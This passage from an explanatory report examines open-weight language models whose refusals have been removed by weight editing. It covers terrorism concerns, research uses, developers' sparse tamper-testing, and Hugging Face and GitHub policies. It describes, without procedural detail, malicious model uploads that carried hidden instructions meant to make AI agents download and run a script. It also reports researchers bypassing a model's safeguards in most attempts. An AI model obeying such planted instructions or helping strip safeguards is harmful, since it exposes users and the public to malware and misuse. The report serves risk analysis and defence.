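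Adam Hadley, who directs the organization, considers the ability to remove a model's refusals a greater strategic problem than these failures. Other terrorism researchers have argued that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology, and that AI will make them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley accepts most of this but thinks an edited model on a private computer fits that description well, because it needs no account and no provider can watch the user or cut them off. His argument about what terrorists might choose is reasonable, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it measured only what models will answer.

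The organization has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not say how many involved an edited model. If most involved ordinary chatbots, the cases would support better refusal and monitoring on hosted services but provide little evidence about weight edits.

### Legitimate uses

Some people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Shi and colleagues point out that security researchers need models that will discuss malware, phishing and the exploitation of software flaws, and that a model is of little use to them if it refuses whenever a prompt contains alarming words. A researcher at NCITE told NPR that police can use edited models to simulate possible attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by 何, thinks publishing these models carries clear risks but accepts that they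 help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

Edited models are also useful for studying over-refusal. When a model declines a harmless medical question, a researcher may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing despite having it. Comparing the model with an edited copy helps to tell which, and Yoon and colleagues made such a comparison.

People disagree about how much of the demand is of this kind. The developer of the one-command program claims that it comes mostly from legitimate research, but there is no survey of users to support this. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks. According to the same story, Arditi asks for something in between, such as ways to customize a model without removing all its safeguards. For example, a security firm could get help analyzing malware from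 a model that still refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent.

### What developers test and report

Hadley recommends that developers edit their own models before release and publish the results. Few have done anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documents for ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organization, as of October 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of a tampered model, in which Wallace and colleagues removed refusal by training, not by a data-free edit.

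None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training. Six mentioned removing harmful material from their training data, but Alibaba and Google each wrote no more than three sentences about it, and some of the descriptions were about later stages of training, not pre-training. The filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, but a company that had solved this problem would have good reason to say so.

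The survey ended before DDO, INSEP and Fool's Gold appeared, and some developers may have done more since. But in July 2026, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had come with a published test of this kind. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

Government evaluators have not filled the gap. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before the company released the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. But they tested the version Moonshot was hosting, with its safety training intact, so the assessment did not measure how an edited copy would behave.

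### Platforms and governments

Hugging Face does not ban models for failing to refuse harmful requests. According to 何, its content policy forbids models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the site removed a version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 model that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other edited models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 described as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. An uploader can therefore avoid this rule largely by leaving the purpose out of the description.

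GitHub also judges a project by its context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. It prohibits projects designed to produce sexual material involving minors, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. A general program for removing refusals has no such stated purpose.

Uncensored models are labeled more often than they are removed. Lin and colleagues found that 16.5% of the uncensored models they counted carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which leaves the files available.

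Copying by other people also limits the effect of removing a model. Garcia and colleagues counted about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies, so acting against a few accounts could in theory achieve more than removing originals one by one. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The researchers write that its files survive elsewhere as further copies, but do not say how many.

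*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a security firm found five malicious uploads, most of them labeled uncensored or abliterated. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The harm fell on people who wanted an uncensored model. Hugging Face had disabled all five uploads by November 29, 2026, but one of the files was still available through Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

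US federal rules do not cover edited models. Some companies have agreed to let the government check new models before release, but Gizmodo reports that the arrangement exempts open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives in April 2026. Any rule aimed at the people who make the edits would have to cover more than 1,000 accounts, many of them belonging to anonymous hobbyists, whereas a rule requiring tests before release would apply to a few dozen developers at most.

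### How much harm a stronger safeguard would prevent

Estimating this requires knowing how many people attempt serious harm with an edited model, how many of them would fail without it, and how many a better defense would stop. The experiments described earlier address only the last question. The first is hard to answer because people run these models on their own machines, so the developer receives no record of what they ask. Advice from a text model also seldom leaves a trace that investigators can find. With image generators, they can at least find the images, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update said that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

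The second number depends on what else attackers could use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the unedited GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and they note that the same capabilities also help defenders. If their figures are roughly right, protecting GLM-5.3's refusals from weight edits would have stopped very few attackers, because most could have used the model as it was. Others could have switched to an older edited model, which would have been good enough for many tasks.

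A developer could learn more by releasing a model with one of the newer defenses and recording how long a working edited version takes to appear, how capable that version is, and whether people download it or choose a different model. This would test the defense against real attackers, who have more time and more varied methods than the researchers who tested it, though it would not show how many crimes the defense prevented.
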